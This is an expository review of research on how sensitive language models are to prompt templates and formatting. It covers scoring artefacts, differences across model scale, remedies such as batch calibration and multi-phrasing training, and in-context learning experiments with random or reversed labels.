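One of Hua and colleagues' templates ends by asking the model to respond with "Option" followed by its choice. Suppose the right choice is C and the model's next-token probabilities are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Option | 0.960 |
| A | 0.012 |
| C | 0.008 |
| B | 0.004 |
| D | 0.002 |

If the model writes freely, it begins with "Option" and then gives, say, C, in the format the prompt specifies. A scorer that ranks only the four letters as next tokens picks A and marks the model wrong. Its choice uses less than 3% of the probability and ignores "Option", the word the model was about to write. With a template that ends in "Answer:", nearly all of the probability might fall on the letters, and the same scorer would then grade the same knowledge correctly.

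Rules that compare text can make similar mistakes. A common score for short answers is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer). If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", precision and recall are both one half, so a correct answer gets 0.5.

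These errors make a model look sensitive to formatting when they affect some templates more than others. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly under two templates, but the scorer marks all 90 correct under the first and only 60 under the second, the measured spread is 30 points and the true spread is zero.

Whether such cases count as model failures depends on who reads the answer. A person would accept "Option C", but a program that expects a single letter might reject it. If the prompt clearly asked for a single letter, the model failed to follow an instruction. With Hua and colleagues' template, the model would be following the instruction, and the error would be in the scoring.

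### Grading by meaning

To separate the two explanations, Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. The templates varied the instruction, the option labels and the way of asking for a response. For multiple-choice questions, they compared scoring by likelihood ranking with scoring by an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the model's written response, and decided whether the response matched the reference.

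Results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, strongly support this argument. Under likelihood ranking, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged across templates from 25%, which is what guessing among four options would give, to 90%. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points, which is large enough within that range to mean that the templates split into a high group and a low group. The model is unlikely to have lost its knowledge of science under some templates, so the ranking probably failed to capture its answers.

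With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The text of the paper also gives an accuracy range of 0.17 under the judge, but both figures can't be right. For 12 values with range R, the standard deviation is smallest when ten of them lie exactly halfway between the other two:

smallest standard deviation = R/√24 = 0.17/4.9 ≈ 0.035

That is seven times the reported value. The paper's table gives 0.0046 with Gemini as the judge and 0.0048 with GPT-4o-mini, so the range is probably wrong. A range of 0.017 would fit those values.

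Hua and colleagues also measured how well the rankings of models agreed between templates, using Spearman's rank correlation. For K models,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (K(K² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's ranks under two templates. With four models, swapping two neighbours gives 0.8, and reversing the whole order gives −1. The table shows the average over all pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Likelihood ranking, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
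|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The middle two columns are the fair comparison. Adding three proprietary models makes the ranking look more stable, probably because a much stronger model outscores a weaker one with any template. Among the four open models, the order barely changed on ARC-Challenge but changed considerably on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both results used the same templates and judge, so the paper's general conclusion that models are robust to prompt templates fits the easier benchmark better.

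Three students marked 3,600 answers, and their majority verdicts mostly matched the judge's, with a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On NarrativeQA, which asks for short answers about stories, the kappa was only 0.67, but the students' agreement with one another was just slightly higher, at 0.69.

### Why the results are not like for like

| Study | Main models | What changed | Scoring |
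|---|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues | LLaMA-2, Falcon, GPT-3.5 | Separators, spacing, casing, option labels | Likelihood ranking or prefix matching |
| Mizrahi and colleagues | Flan-T5, LLaMA-based and other open models | Wording of the instruction | Exact string match or a benchmark's own script |
| Su and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, GPT-4o | Character between demonstrations | Evaluation harness |
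| Hua and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2, Ministral, GPT and Gemini models | Instruction, option labels and request for a response | Likelihood ranking or string rules, compared with a judge |

Hua and colleagues did not rerun the earlier experiments with a better scorer. They used multiple-choice templates without demonstrations, so they could not test the separator between demonstrations or most of the few-shot formats in Sclar and colleagues' grammar. A model could be robust to a reworded question and still have trouble telling where one example ends and the next begins.

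Their multiple-choice comparison also changes both the scoring method and whether the model writes out a response. Likelihood ranking uses the model's probabilities at a single point, whereas the judge grades a full written response. The judge is instructed to ignore any explanation and look only at the final answer, so a model could work through the question before choosing. Some of the added stability could therefore come from letting the model write, rather than from the change in scoring.

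NarrativeQA and MATH, a set of competition problems, give a cleaner test, because both methods grade written answers. On NarrativeQA, replacing word-level F1 with the judge raised the average rank correlation from 0.59 (given as 0.40 in the paper's text) to 0.87. On MATH, the correlation was 0.96 under both methods. The rule-based scorer for MATH recognises equivalent expressions, so the problem is with scorers that reject correct answers, which a good set of rules can avoid as well as a judge can.

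The most direct evidence about the older results comes from a small test of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat-tuned relative of one of the models that Sclar and colleagues used. When the scoring changed from rules to the judge, the model's standard deviation across paraphrased prompts fell from 0.141 to 0.018, and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. Scoring therefore likely inflated some of the early figures for rewording, though the test is weaker evidence about few-shot layout.

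Comparing two of the studies also raises doubts about the separator results. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1-8B scored between 42% and 48% in Su and colleagues' tests, whatever the separator, but averaged 83% when Hua and colleagues used the judge. The prompts also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to scoring alone. Still, if a set-up registers only about half of a model's ability, its scores could change considerably while that ability stays the same. Settling this would require saving the written answers from the separator and format experiments and grading the same text with both scoring methods.

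### Stable averages can hide unstable answers

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right under each of two templates. If the 20 errors are on the same questions both times, the template made no difference. If they are on entirely different questions, 40 answers changed between right and wrong. The spread and standard deviation of accuracy are zero in both cases.

Hua and colleagues' human annotations could be used to tell these cases apart. For each benchmark, the students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The paper reports how often a question received the same verdict under every template.

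| Benchmark | Model | Same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2-9B | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2-9B | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2-9B | 52% |
| All six | | 73% |

For 27% of the questions overall, and 48% on GPQA Diamond, at least one template changed whether the answer was right, although Hua and colleagues read the figures above as evidence that templates have minimal impact. These changes cannot have come from rigid matching rules, because people marked the answers, or from random sampling, because the models always chose the most probable token. On MATH, the demonstrations also differed between templates, so wording and layout may not explain all of the changes there.

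Agreement across all 12 templates is a demanding test. If each template independently had a 2% chance of changing the verdict, about 22% of questions would still show at least one change. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, use a measure that depends less on a single odd template. For each question, they calculate the share of pairs of prompts that disagree about correctness. With 12 prompts and k wrong answers,

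S = k(12 − k)/66

One wrong answer gives 0.17, three give 0.41, and an even split gives the maximum of 0.55. The average over questions is the chance that the model answers correctly with one of two different prompts, picked at random, and incorrectly with the other.

On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, this average was 0.15 for GPT-4o and 0.07 for Llama-3-70B, although GPT-4o was more accurate overall (80% against 71%). HumanEval runs the code against tests, so a correct program doesn't lose marks for being written differently. Zhuo and colleagues found that Llama tended to fail hard problems under every prompt, while GPT-4o often solved them under some prompts. A model can therefore have low sensitivity because it consistently gets problems wrong.

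They also found that on CommonsenseQA, models were most sensitive on the questions where they were least confident, as measured by the probability of their chosen option. This may help explain the GPQA Diamond result. When two options have nearly equal logits, a small shift from a new template is enough to change the answer. Across many such questions, the gains and losses can largely cancel out in the average.

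Scores from a judge model aren't always stable across rewordings either. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests, Zhuo and colleagues had GPT-4 models rewrite each request twice and used another GPT-4 model to score the responses from 0 to 1. Scores for the same request differed by an average of 0.25–0.27 between versions, nearly as much as the 0.28 difference between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B on identical requests. On the easier AlpacaEval, the differences between versions were only 0.01–0.04, compared with 0.17 between the two Llama models. But the judge compares each response with one from a reference model, and its verdicts may be inconsistent when the two are close in quality. Some of the variation on Arena Hard could therefore come from the judge rather than the models, and measuring how much would require repeated verdicts on the same responses.

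## Whether scale, training and reasoning remove the sensitivity

Most of the largest format effects come from models released in 2023 and 2024. Those results are mainly of historical interest unless larger and better-trained models are also sensitive to format, in which case developers will have to keep testing several versions of every prompt. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) conclude in *When Punctuation Matters* that scale improves robustness. Sadrieh (2026) argues in a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, that much of the problem remains at larger scale, and cites measurements by Cao and colleagues on the Llama-2-chat models. Average performance improved between the versions with 7 and 70 billion parameters, but the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 to 0.156.

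### Larger models from OpenAI and DeepSeek

In an early comparison, He, Rungta and colleagues (2024) tested much bigger changes than a new separator. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* reports how OpenAI models performed when given the same content as plain text, as Markdown (which marks headings with symbols), and as JSON and YAML (which lay text out as labelled data fields). The table shows the gap in points between the best and worst layouts for three of the four models.

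| Test | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4-32k | GPT-4 Turbo preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.7 | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 19.6 | 54.3 | 3.7 |
| Names in financial text | 12.6 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Java to C# | 11.9 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| C# to Java | 8.7 | 7.1 | 15.0 |
| HumanEval-X (code translation) | 6.8 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| FIND (interpreting functions) | 10.7 | 4.5 | 0.6 |

He and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust. Each GPT-4 model had a smaller gap between prompt formats than GPT-3.5 on five of the seven tests, but a larger one on the other two. GPT-4-32k had the biggest gap in the table, scoring 76% on HumanEval with plain text and 22% with JSON. The JSON prompt may have led the model to write worse programs, or to write good programs inside extra text that the test software couldn't run.

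The same researchers measured how often a model gave identical responses under two layouts. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, only 16% of responses matched between Markdown and JSON, while the GPT-4 models' responses matched more than half the time for every pair of layouts. Some of GPT-3.5's mismatches were probably differences in wording rather than in the option chosen. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 50% with Markdown and 60% with JSON, so even if its correct answers under the two layouts were unrelated, it would have picked the same correct option on about 30% of questions.

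Seleznyov and colleagues provide better evidence that sensitivity is lower in larger models. They tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten classification and multiple-choice tasks, with two demonstrations in each prompt. They made small format changes like those in Sclar and colleagues' grammar.

| Model | Accuracy | Average spread (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 19.0 |
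| DeepSeek V3 | 74% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 3.2 |

GPT-4.1 was barely more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B, but its spread was about a sixth as large. The two models' accuracies were too close to explain this difference, although a model that gets nearly everything right does have little room to vary. The spread still reached 8 to 10 points on individual tasks, which the averages hide.

### How words interact across 50 open models

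The broadest comparison covers 50 open models and looks beyond the final answer. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measure how a new template changes the effect of combinations of words in the question. They replace some of the words with a mask token and record a score v, the log-odds that the model gives to the correct answer. The interaction of a set of words S is

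I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|S′|) · v(S′), summed over every subset S′ of S

where v(S′) is the score when only the words in S′ are visible. One of their examples is "green hand", an idiom for a beginner. Suppose the log-odds of "beginner" are −3 with both words masked, −2.8 with only "green" visible, −2.5 with only "hand" visible and 1 with both visible. The interaction of the pair is 1 + 2.8 + 2.5 − 3 = 3.3. This is the part of the score that the two words produce only in combination.

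A question with 13 words has 8,192 such sets, and the researchers compute a second group of the same size for cases where any one of several words is enough. Most interactions are close to zero, so they keep only those above a threshold under at least one of two templates. If I and I′ are the normalised values of an interaction under the two templates, their measure, Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity (IPS), is the average of

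|I − I′| / ((|I| + |I′|)/2)

The ratio is 0 if an interaction stays the same, 0.67 if it doubles and 2 if it changes sign. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template lowered the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" only slightly, from 0.62 to 0.61. But the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model's answer changed from right to wrong.

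On ARC and MMLU questions with five templates each, IPS ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B. If every interaction kept its sign but changed in size by a factor of 4.5, the score would be about 1.27, so even the steadiest model is far from stable by this measure. Qin and colleagues found four factors that go with lower scores:

- **Size.** Within a model series, IPS fell as the number of parameters rose.
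- **Fine-tuning.** Almost all instruction-tuned and chat models scored lower than their base versions.
- **Dense architecture.** Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks, scored higher than dense models, which use all their weights for every token. This held even when the two kinds used a similar number of parameters per token.
- **Demonstrations.** Every model they tested scored lower with demonstrations, and for most models the largest fall came from the first one.

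The last result is compatible with Sclar and colleagues' finding that the spread hardly changed between one demonstration and five, because most of the benefit may come from having any demonstration at all. On the task-selection account, a single example could rule out many of the tasks an odd template suggests.

The four factors mainly stabilized interactions among up to a third of a question's words. Interactions among more than two-thirds of the words were the least stable and barely improved. Qin and colleagues infer that models represent complex patterns unreliably, but arithmetic may explain part of the instability. Calculating the interaction among ten words requires adding and subtracting 1,024 scores. If a new template shifted each score by a small, independent amount, the typical shift in the total would be 32 times the typical shift in a single score.

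IPS also treats weak and strong interactions alike, so a change from 0.11 to −0.01 counts as much as one from 0.9 to −0.9. This may help explain why most interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same. The interactions add up exactly to the model's score on every masked version of the question, which is why the researchers regard them as the model's internal logic. The formula guarantees this match for any function of the words, so it is not evidence of how the network computes its answer.

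The ranking of models is more convincing than this interpretation. Models with lower IPS also tended to give the same answer under more templates, and the four factors had similar effects on open-ended requests with reworded or reordered instructions.

### Reasoning models

Writing out its steps might help a reasoning model recover from a misleading prompt. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. One prompt just asked for the answer, another described an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and a third told the model to respond with only a letter.

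| Model | Simple question | Expert and method | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% |

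No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between prompts. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, Ku also showed statistically that every difference was smaller than two points. Ku could not show this for any comparison on the two distilled models, which were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

The high scores left little room for variation, but they also limit how many individual answers can have switched between right and wrong. GPT-5 got about 12 of the 1,037 questions wrong with the simple prompt and 15 with the expert prompt, so at most about 27 answers can have switched. The 7-billion-parameter distilled model got more than 400 wrong with each prompt, so hundreds of its answers could have switched even though its averages were nearly equal.

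On a smaller test of 77 questions, DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B had scored 53%, 60% and 70% under the three prompts. The difference was statistically significant, but it disappeared on the larger set. Some other prompt effects reported on small test sets may also disappear on larger ones.

Ku changed the instructions rather than separators or casing, so the results do not directly address formatting. They also don't show that reasoning causes the stability. Switching off the thinking phase in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the only two models that allowed it, lowered accuracy by up to 8 points, but this experiment did not test whether accuracy also varied more between prompts. A direct test would run all three prompts in both modes, on questions hard enough to produce more errors.

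*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, June 2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion, reporting that small changes in phrasing can alter clinical advice. However, it tested older models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and BioBERT, a medical model built on an architecture from 2018. In one example, a model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, then changed its answer to pulmonary edema when the sentences were rearranged.

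Some of the study's substitutions may also change the meaning. Alkaeed gives "stethoscope" as an example of a synonym for "auscultation", but auscultation is listening to the body and a stethoscope is the instrument used to do it. In such cases, a changed answer would not always be an error.

The newest models these studies tested, including GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and the Qwen3 models, were released in 2025. The downward trend in sensitivity gives some reason to expect that models released in 2026 are less sensitive, but none of these studies tested one.

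### The distance between two prompts inside a model

Knowing that sensitivity falls with scale doesn't explain why it exists. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, approach this by treating the later layers of a model as a smooth function. Let h₀ and h₁ be the vectors that two equivalent prompts produce at some layer, and let y be the correct next token. For a small difference between the vectors, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

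log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here g is the gradient, which describes how quickly the log probability changes as h₀ moves in each direction. A dot product can't be larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

|change in log probability| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

Suppose the gradient has length 0.1 and the vectors are 70 apart. The bound is then 7, which would allow the token's probability to change by a factor of about 1,100. The predicted change reaches this bound if the difference between the vectors lies exactly along the gradient, and is zero if the difference is at right angles to it.

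Liu and Chu measured the distance between equivalent prompts and the gradient in 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance grew from nearly zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. They contrast the growing distance with ResNet, an image classifier, which brought pictures of the same class closer together through much of the network. They attribute language models' sensitivity to this spreading, which leaves no guarantee that a model will treat equivalent prompts alike.

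The bound is useful because it separates two ways a model can be steady. The model can give equivalent prompts similar vectors, or its output can respond weakly to the differences that remain. But a high bound doesn't imply a large effect, because the bound doesn't account for the direction of those differences. The bound is also approximate, since the expansion is reliable only for small differences and a distance of 70 may be too large. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors and that they considered only one next token.

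The comparison with ResNet is weaker than it looks. ResNet's vectors were scaled to length 1 before distances were measured, so no two could be more than 2 apart. The distance of 70 must therefore come from unscaled vectors. Vectors in a transformer often get longer as layers add to them, so the distance between two prompts' vectors can grow even if the angle between them stays the same.

Some differences between the vectors are also necessary. For example, under Hua and colleagues' "Option" template, a model should not begin its answer with the letter, so a measure based on the probability of one fixed token can make a correct model look unreliable.

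Liu and Chu also found that the choice of template explained more of the variation in the correct token's logit than the choice of question did, in every model except two small GPT-2 models. But a template that raised every token's logit by the same amount would add to the variation explained by template without changing any probability.

The bound tracks sensitivity to some extent, since within each model series a higher average bound went with a higher score on the measure from *ProSA*. Forcing the two vectors to be identical at a chosen layer also consistently reduced sensitivity. This confirms that the difference between the vectors matters, but almost any network would give more similar outputs after such a change. The experiment doesn't show why training produces the difference or which part of it affects the answer.

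### Correcting scores and combining formats

Several remedies leave the model's weights alone. Seleznyov and colleagues compared them with fine-tuning on eight open models of up to 9 billion parameters, using 52 tasks and ten formats. The most successful, batch calibration, corrects a format's general preference for certain labels:

corrected score(y, x) = log P(y | x) − average of log P(y | x′) over a batch of inputs x′

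Suppose a model's log-odds of "positive" for three reviews are +2, −1 and −1, so it correctly labels the first positive and the other two negative. A new separator adds 2 to each, giving +4, +1 and +1, and the model now labels all three positive. Subtracting their average, 2, restores the original values.

A template ensemble instead averages the model's probabilities over several formats. For fine-tuning, the researchers trained on examples in varied formats using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The baseline was ordinary prompting with two demonstrations.

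| Method | Spread compared with the baseline | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Smaller on 6 of 8 models | Higher |
| Template ensemble | Smaller on 4 of 8 | Lower |
| LoRA with varied formats | Smaller on 1, larger on 1, no clear difference on 6 | Much higher |

Batch calibration needs no labelled data and adds almost no computation, but it works best when the labels are fairly evenly distributed. Suppose a batch contains nine positive reviews with average log-odds of +1 and one negative review at −1. The batch average is 0.8, and subtracting it moves a positive review at +0.5 to −0.3, which gives it the wrong label. When researchers made one class 90% of the examples, batch calibration's average rank among the five methods worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, the largest decline of any method.

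It also needs access to probabilities, which commercial providers don't always offer. For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, Seleznyov and colleagues took a majority vote over the answers from several formats. This reduced the spread in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task. The average spread fell from 3.2 points to 1.8 for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3. Voting requires running the model once for each format.

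The scoring method also made a large difference. With Gemma-2-9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 16 points when the model wrote its answer and 1.5 when Seleznyov and colleagues picked the most probable option. Hua and colleagues found instead that ranking options by probability exaggerated sensitivity. The two results may be compatible, because Seleznyov and colleagues graded written answers by exact match, which can also exaggerate sensitivity. Their prompts also included demonstrations, which make the ranking more reliable by showing the model that a bare label should come next. Neither study supports a general rule that ranking or writing is more stable.

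### Training on several phrasings at once

Sadrieh tried to build robustness into the weights. He trained four models on 48 datasets, with several human-written phrasings for each, and tested them on 11 new datasets. He first asked whether some phrasings are simply bad or whether the best phrasing depends on the question. His measure compares the gap between the best and worst phrasing for the whole dataset with the average gap for a single question:

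interaction share = 1 − (gap for the dataset) / (average gap per question)

If one phrasing is best for every question and another is worst for every question, the two gaps are equal and the share is 0. The share averaged 54% across models and datasets. It exceeded 70% on ANLI and WiC but was 15% on HellaSwag, where a few phrasings worked badly for almost every question.

Sadrieh concludes that choosing better phrasings can't solve the problem and that a remedy has to work at the level of the individual question. The second conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a model answers "yes" to every question under one phrasing and "no" under another, and half the correct answers are "yes". Both phrasings score 50%, so the dataset-level gap between them is zero. The model gets every question right under one phrasing and wrong under the other, so the interaction share is 100%. Yet the model has just one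 general bias under each phrasing, which batch calibration might remove.

During training, each phrasing of the same examples produces its own gradient, and the usual method averages them. In Llama-3.2-1B, at least two phrasings had gradients of opposite sign on 57% of the parameters, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the gradients' magnitude. A parameter counts toward the 57% even if only one phrasing differs from the rest, however small its gradient. Five unrelated gradients would conflict on about 94% of parameters, so the phrasings agree much more than they would by chance. Their gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.54.

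Sadrieh adapted two existing methods for merging models to deal with these conflicts. The first, Prompt-TIES, works in three steps:

1. For each phrasing, it sets the smallest 20% of the gradient values to zero.
2. For each parameter, it adds up the remaining values and takes the sign of the total.
3. It averages only the values with that sign.

If five phrasings give a parameter the values 4, 3, 2, −1 and −2, and none falls in the smallest 20%, ordinary averaging gives 1.2 and Prompt-TIES gives 3. The second method, Prompt-DARE, drops values at random in the first step and scales up the rest.

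On the two small models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, the methods roughly halved the variance of a question's score across phrasings, but barely changed the gap between the best and worst phrasings for a whole dataset. On the two models with 8 billion parameters, the advantage disappeared. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, because updates to its added matrices may not combine well parameter by parameter. But both small models were fully fine-tuned and both large ones were trained with LoRA, so the experiment can't separate the effect of LoRA from that of size.

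The variance measure can also improve when a model becomes consistently wrong. It covers only questions that the model gets right under at least one phrasing, so a question drops out if training makes the model wrong under all of them. Sadrieh inspected six difficult examples. Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every phrasing in four of them, and at least one of those answers was wrong. The Qwen3-0.6B result is better evidence of real improvement than the Llama-3.2-1B result, because the merging methods were both the most accurate and the most consistent on Qwen, while accuracy fell on Llama.

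### Whether a working remedy identifies the cause

A majority vote reduces variation whether formats suggest different tasks, disturb attention heads or just produce answers that the scoring software rejects. Its success with GPT-4.1 is therefore almost no evidence of why that model is sensitive.

Batch calibration is more informative because it can correct only one kind of error, a format's tendency to favor certain labels across many inputs. Its success on six of eight models suggests that this tendency accounts for much of the spread on classification tasks. But a format could favor a label because it resembles training text where that label was common, as the task-selection account would predict, or because attention heads copy the label from the demonstrations. Batch calibration works the same way in both cases, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right.

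Fine-tuning on varied formats should reduce sensitivity if models are sensitive because some formats are unfamiliar, but LoRA fine-tuning reduced the spread on only one of the eight models. Sadrieh found that training on more phrasings generally improved robustness in two small models, but he used full fine-tuning, varied the wording of instructions rather than their format, and measured robustness differently. The LoRA result suggests that a little exposure to varied formats isn't enough, though it doesn't rule out a larger effect from varied pre-training text.

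Sadrieh found conflicting gradients when training models on several phrasings at once, and reduced variance by merging the gradients to resolve the conflicts. These conflicts may explain why such training removes less sensitivity than it could. Because they arose during that training, they can't explain why a base model is sensitive before it starts.

Another experiment in the thesis bears on Liu and Chu's explanation. Sadrieh found that models whose vectors grouped prompts by question rather than by wording tended to be more accurate, and somewhat more robust on familiar tasks. He then trained the two small models to group prompts by question at the last token. The grouping measure rose from 0.21 and 0.08 to 0.61 in both models, but robustness did not improve, and Qwen3-0.6B's score fell by 4.4 points. Bringing equivalent prompts closer together may have failed to help because the remaining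 differences still lay in directions that affect the answer.

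## What wrong labels and reordered examples show about learning

The remedies in the previous section reduce format effects but do not show whether a model recognises a known task or learns a new one. Researchers can learn more about this by keeping the format of the demonstrations but giving them wrong labels or changing their order. The two views of in-context learning lead to opposite predictions about the effect of wrong labels.

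| Change to the labels | If the model only recognises the task | If the model learns from the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy falls towards guessing |
| Reversed labels | The usual answers continue | The answers reverse |
| "Foo" and "bar" instead of real labels | Accuracy falls to guessing | Accuracy stays high |

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, ran the first of these tests on a large scale. They put 16 demonstrations in each prompt and replaced every label with one drawn at random from the task's label set. They tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They ran each model with both a "direct" method, which picks the label with the highest probability given the input, and a "channel" method, which picks the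 label that makes the input most probable.

Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. When every label was wrong, the demonstrations still gave 92–100% of the benefit of correctly labeled ones in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, GPT-J on classification, performance fell by nearly 10%. Min and colleagues conclude that if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels, these models don't learn new tasks from a prompt. They say the models do learn in a broader sense, by adapting to the kind of input, the set of labels and the layout.

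To find out what made the demonstrations useful, they removed these features one at a time:

- **Inputs.** Replacing the inputs with random sentences from another source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings.
- **Label set.** Replacing the labels with random English words cost 5 to 16 points with the direct method and at most 2 with the channel method, which never has to produce a label.
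- **Pairing.** Listing only the inputs or only the labels was about as bad as giving no demonstrations, or worse.

Min and colleagues call this last feature, the pairing of inputs with labels, "format". Their term doesn't cover separators or casing, so their result doesn't show that punctuation matters more than correct labels.

The pattern fits task recognition well. Reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" identify the task as sentiment classification whether or not the labels are right, and a model can then use what it learned in training. But Min and colleagues mention in a footnote that, with the direct method, several models did no better than chance on many classification datasets. This weakens the evidence, because wrong labels can't lower accuracy much when it is already near chance.

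### Averages that hid the effect of labels

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) re-examines the result dataset by dataset. It fits a straight line to accuracy y against the percentage s of demonstrations with correct labels:

y = β₀ + β₁·s

The slope β₁ measures sensitivity to labels. In the paper's own set-up, it was about 0.31 across 17 datasets. At that slope, replacing correct labels with random ones in a two-class task, which leaves half of them correct on average, would lower performance by about 15 points. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 on individual datasets. On most of the datasets with low slopes, the models performed poorly even with correct labels, as we would expect from the guessing problem.

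In the most striking case, a hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between all correct and all incorrect labels. A model could produce an 80-point gap without learning what hate speech is, by ignoring the inputs and repeating the most common label in its prompt. If 90% of the examples belong to one class, this strategy scores 90% with correct labels and 10% with reversed ones. The paper tested this explanation by using equal numbers of each label on several imbalanced datasets. Sensitivity fell but was still 0.19 for GPT-NeoX and 0.31 for GPT-J, so the proportion of labels explains only part of the effect.

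In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) looked at probabilities as well as accuracy, because the probability of the right label can fall a lot before another label becomes more likely. They tested Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models with every number of demonstrations that would fit in the prompt. The table shows how much random labels lowered the average log probability of the correct answer when the prompt held the most demonstrations.

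| Model | Sentiment (SST-2) | News topics (AG News) | Medical question pairs (MQP) | Entailment (RTE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

A drop of 0.51 means that the correct label typically received about 1.7 times as much probability with correctly labeled demonstrations as with randomly labeled ones. The smaller models did little or no better than guessing on the last two tasks, so random labels could not make them much worse. Wherever a model beat guessing with correct labels, random labels almost always made it worse.

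Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why the 2022 experiments found so little effect from random labels. The experiments scored only the chosen answer, stopped at 16 demonstrations, included just one model above 20 billion parameters, and used some tasks that were probably too hard for the models. The limit of 16 demonstrations matters because random labels did more damage as prompts got longer. In some cases, the first few randomly labeled demonstrations improved the predictions of the small Falcon models, which is what recognition would produce.

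### Reversed and meaningless labels

Reversed labels give a model a consistent rule that contradicts the one it learned in training, whereas random labels contain no rule and can show only whether noise misleads the model. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reversed the labels on six two-class tasks, with 16 demonstrations per class. The classes were balanced, so a model could not succeed by repeating the most common label.

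Answers were graded by the original labels, so a model that follows the reversed rule should score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label reversed. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed all its original answers. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but smaller models stayed near or above 50%. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 also fell only to the level of guessing.

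When the same researchers replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM scored close to chance, while the 540-billion version did much better. Training doesn't teach a model which answer "foo" stands for, so a model that beats chance must have learned this from the prompt.

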